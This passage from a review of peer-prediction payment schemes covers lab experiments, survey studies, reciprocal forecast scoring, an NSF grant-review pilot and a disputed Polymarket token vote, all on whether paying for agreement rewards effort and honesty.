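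That protection against blind agreement is weak. With 100 analysts, one careless answer of "down" restores the bets, and the other 99 each earn 4.90 without doing any research. The experiment did little to test this weakness, because the students had no history of other people's answers to follow.

Pay for accuracy raised the share of tasks in which students did the counting by 23 percentage points over the flat fee. Peer bets raised it by 16 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 27), or 14 after adjusting for student characteristics. Comparing students with their peers therefore produced roughly two-thirds of the extra effort that checking the truth did, though the estimate is imprecise.

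Students who had seen a ball usually picked the box it pointed to under all three payment rules. The payment rule affected how many students did the counting, but made little difference to whether they reported what they found. In the betting group, students who skipped the counting divided their picks roughly in line with the prior, as the theory predicts for people who don't work when others do. The theory also predicts that nobody will count for a flat fee, but many students did.

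The result supports the claim that payments based on peer comparison can reward hidden effort. But the students only chose whether or not to do a short chore, in a session of about nine minutes. The experiment doesn't show whether the bets would keep analysts at a particular level of effort for a week, or whether people would learn over several rounds to agree without doing the work.

### Answers that nobody can check

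Baillon and colleagues then used the bets on questions whose answers could not be checked. In the autumn of 2020 they asked 642 students in the UK about eight situations that Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing an elevator. One group received £1.75. A second received the same fee and also saw how many people had answered "true" the week before. A third received £0.75 plus £1 to bet with, and won or lost a penny for each percentage point their answer rose or fell in popularity from the previous week.

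Bets raised the chance that people admitted to a situation "at least once" by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 in the second. Showing people last week's figures without the bets had no clear effect. Answers about "at least twice" did not follow this pattern.

More admissions don't necessarily mean more honest answers. In the first week, the figures to beat came from a survey that paid a flat fee, so anyone who expected betting to increase admissions had a reason to answer "true", whatever they had done. The second week is better evidence because its figures came from people who had also been betting. Students in the betting group also took longer to answer than those who saw no figures, perhaps because they were trying to remember. But in the second week, students who saw the figures without betting took about as long as those who bet, so some of the extra time may have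 been spent reading.

A larger group of studies uses the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are scored on both. In most of these studies, the researchers don't explain the scoring. They only assure participants that honesty will earn them the most, a practice Lehmann calls the intimidation method.

The assurance seems to work. In a study by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who had to donate gave 44% of their earnings, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. With the assurance, the hypothetical answer fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on donating to a public good. Support was 40% when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with the assurance.

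These studies test whether people believe the experimenter, since participants who don't know a payment rule can't respond to its details. The assurance that honesty pays best is also not strictly true, because it depends on others being honest and on the theory's other assumptions. Participants who discover this may stop believing such promises. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the rule itself, because it gave no assurance and instead showed people their scores as they went along. They gradually claimed to recognize fewer made-up names, though Lehmann considers this weak evidence. In all of these studies people already knew the answer, so the studies provide almost no evidence about paying for research.

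The peer truth serum, a different scheme, pays for agreement but pays more when the shared answer is otherwise rare. It has had some small successes:

- Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (2016), tried a version in which students graded one another's work in a real class. By Lehmann's account, it improved the data slightly but significantly, as did a later trial with online workers. Both trials explained only the scheme's basic features, and it's unclear how well participants understood it.
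- *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports that bonuses of this kind corrected biases that workers shared, and raised accuracy by up to 80%. That figure is the best case, not the average.

For other multi-question schemes, much of the evidence comes from simulation. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (2016), applied several of them to three million peer assessments from online courses. This shows how large and variable the payments would be. But the students had graded without these payments, so we can't tell from the data whether they would have read more carefully to earn them, or coordinated their grades on something easier to see.

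Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models, whose answers to difficult questions people often can't check. They use the score to evaluate models and as a reward for training them. A model in training doesn't have to decide whether a fee is worth a week of work, as a human expert would, so even a good result with models wouldn't show how experts respond to the same rule.

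### Forecasts scored against other forecasts

Paying forecasters for accuracy is impractical when the outcome is decades away. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) instead paid forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters would say. They tested this on questions that would soon have answers, so they could compare it with scoring on real outcomes.

In early June 2021, participants on Prolific forecast ten quantities for June 30, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, there were 1,284 participants in three groups. Everyone earned $5, and each group had five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts were closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in an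 earlier tournament. In the third, they went to people chosen at random.

| | Scored on outcomes | Scored against the panel | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 423 | 428 | 433 |
| Median error of the central forecast | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Median error across the full range | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |
| Median time spent, in minutes | 41.5 | 43.8 | 37.1 |
| Median sources consulted per question | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

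Zero on the error scale is the unscored group's mean, and lower is better. For the central forecast, the group scored against the panel and the group scored on real outcomes were indistinguishable, and both were more accurate than the unscored group. When participants had to give a full range of possibilities, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against the panel. The two scored groups were similar in time spent and sources used, though these are only rough measures of effort. An average prize of about $1.17 per person was enough to produce these differences.

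This is the strongest result for any scheme that compares people with their peers, but the design left out the hardest part of the problem, which is motivating two groups that have only each other to match. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so they had their own reason to work. Lehmann points out that participants may simply have treated the panel's forecasts as a good stand-in for the truth. The test is therefore closer to paying people on a noisy proxy than to pure peer comparison. There would be no such panel for a question about the year 2100, because the outcome would come too late to award prizes.

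Karger and colleagues recognize that forecasters could agree on a lazy answer. In theory, they can prevent this by including a forecaster whom everyone knows to be diligent. In their example, three people win a prize only if all three forecasts match, so the other two have to do the work to match the diligent one. That argument depends on the prize requiring unanimity. In practice, they score people against the median forecast of the other team, and one diligent member of a team of twelve hardly changes the median. They therefore also rely on recruiting people who care about their reputations and watching how the teams reason.

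Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. The proposed solution is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works better for widely available facts than for the specialist knowledge a principal might hire an expert to provide.

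In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US Covid-19 deaths, with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' estimates were fairly similar, but because the payments rewarded similarity, this doesn't show that the estimates were right. Estimates for policies that weren't adopted can never be checked against actual deaths. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also using the method for long-range scenarios, where a direct test would mean waiting until the forecast dates.

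Some prediction markets also pay traders without using the true answer, basing payment on the market's own closing price instead. Lehmann describes two experiments that compare them with ordinary markets. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and found the two kinds of market equally accurate. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realized that their market was unusual. The experiment also showed people the draws for free, so it didn't test whether such a market would pay for research. Slamka and colleagues (2012) had 78 participants, and found that markets paying by closing price were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. On yes-or-no questions, they did no better than chance.

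### Grant reviews and token votes

In 2013, a US National Science Foundation program asked applicants to review and rank other proposals submitted to it. Instead of paying money for agreement, it moved each applicant's own proposal up or down depending on how well their ranking matched the overall one. According to the instructions, which Azrieli quotes, the adjustment "provides an incentive to each PI to make an honest and thorough assessment" (a PI, or principal investigator, is the scientist who leads a project).

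The theory supports this claim only in part. Reading the proposals carefully helps a reviewer predict the overall ranking, but so does guessing which ones will appeal to everybody. A reviewer who admires an unconventional proposal but expects the others to dislike it does better by ranking it low. These reviewers were also competing with the proposals they ranked, so they had a stake in the decision, which the matching contract does not account for.

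The pilot can't separate these effects because it applied the rule to every proposal in the round. A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the adjustment, then compare their rankings with a measure of quality from outside the group. The evidence from Mechanical Turk has a similar limit. Employers there commonly give one task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match. The wide use of this practice suggests that employers find it worthwhile, but it isn't evidence of how much of the agreement comes from careful work.

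The stakes for agreeing are also higher in some online betting markets, which settle their contracts by vote. Holders of a particular digital token vote on what happened. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose some of their tokens. The facts are usually public, so the vote tests honesty much more than effort. Unlike in the laboratory games, votes count in proportion to tokens, so a voter with many tokens can help create the majority that everyone is trying to match. Voters may also have bet on the outcome.

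In March 2025, holders of a token called UMA settled a contract on the betting site Polymarket about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. About $7 million was at stake. They voted "yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal. Traders accused a large token holder of swinging the result. Polymarket said the outcome went against its clarification of the rules but gave no refunds.

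The dispute shows that a reward for joining the majority won't always lead voters to the outcome that bettors expected. A single case can't show how often such votes go wrong, since easy questions attract little attention. An outsider could even corrupt such a vote for free. Suppose each voter earns 10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise, and the outsider credibly promises 11 to anyone who votes "yes" and ends up in the minority. Voting "yes" then earns more whether "yes" wins (10 rather than nothing) or loses (11 rather than 10), so everyone votes "yes" and the outsider pays nothing.
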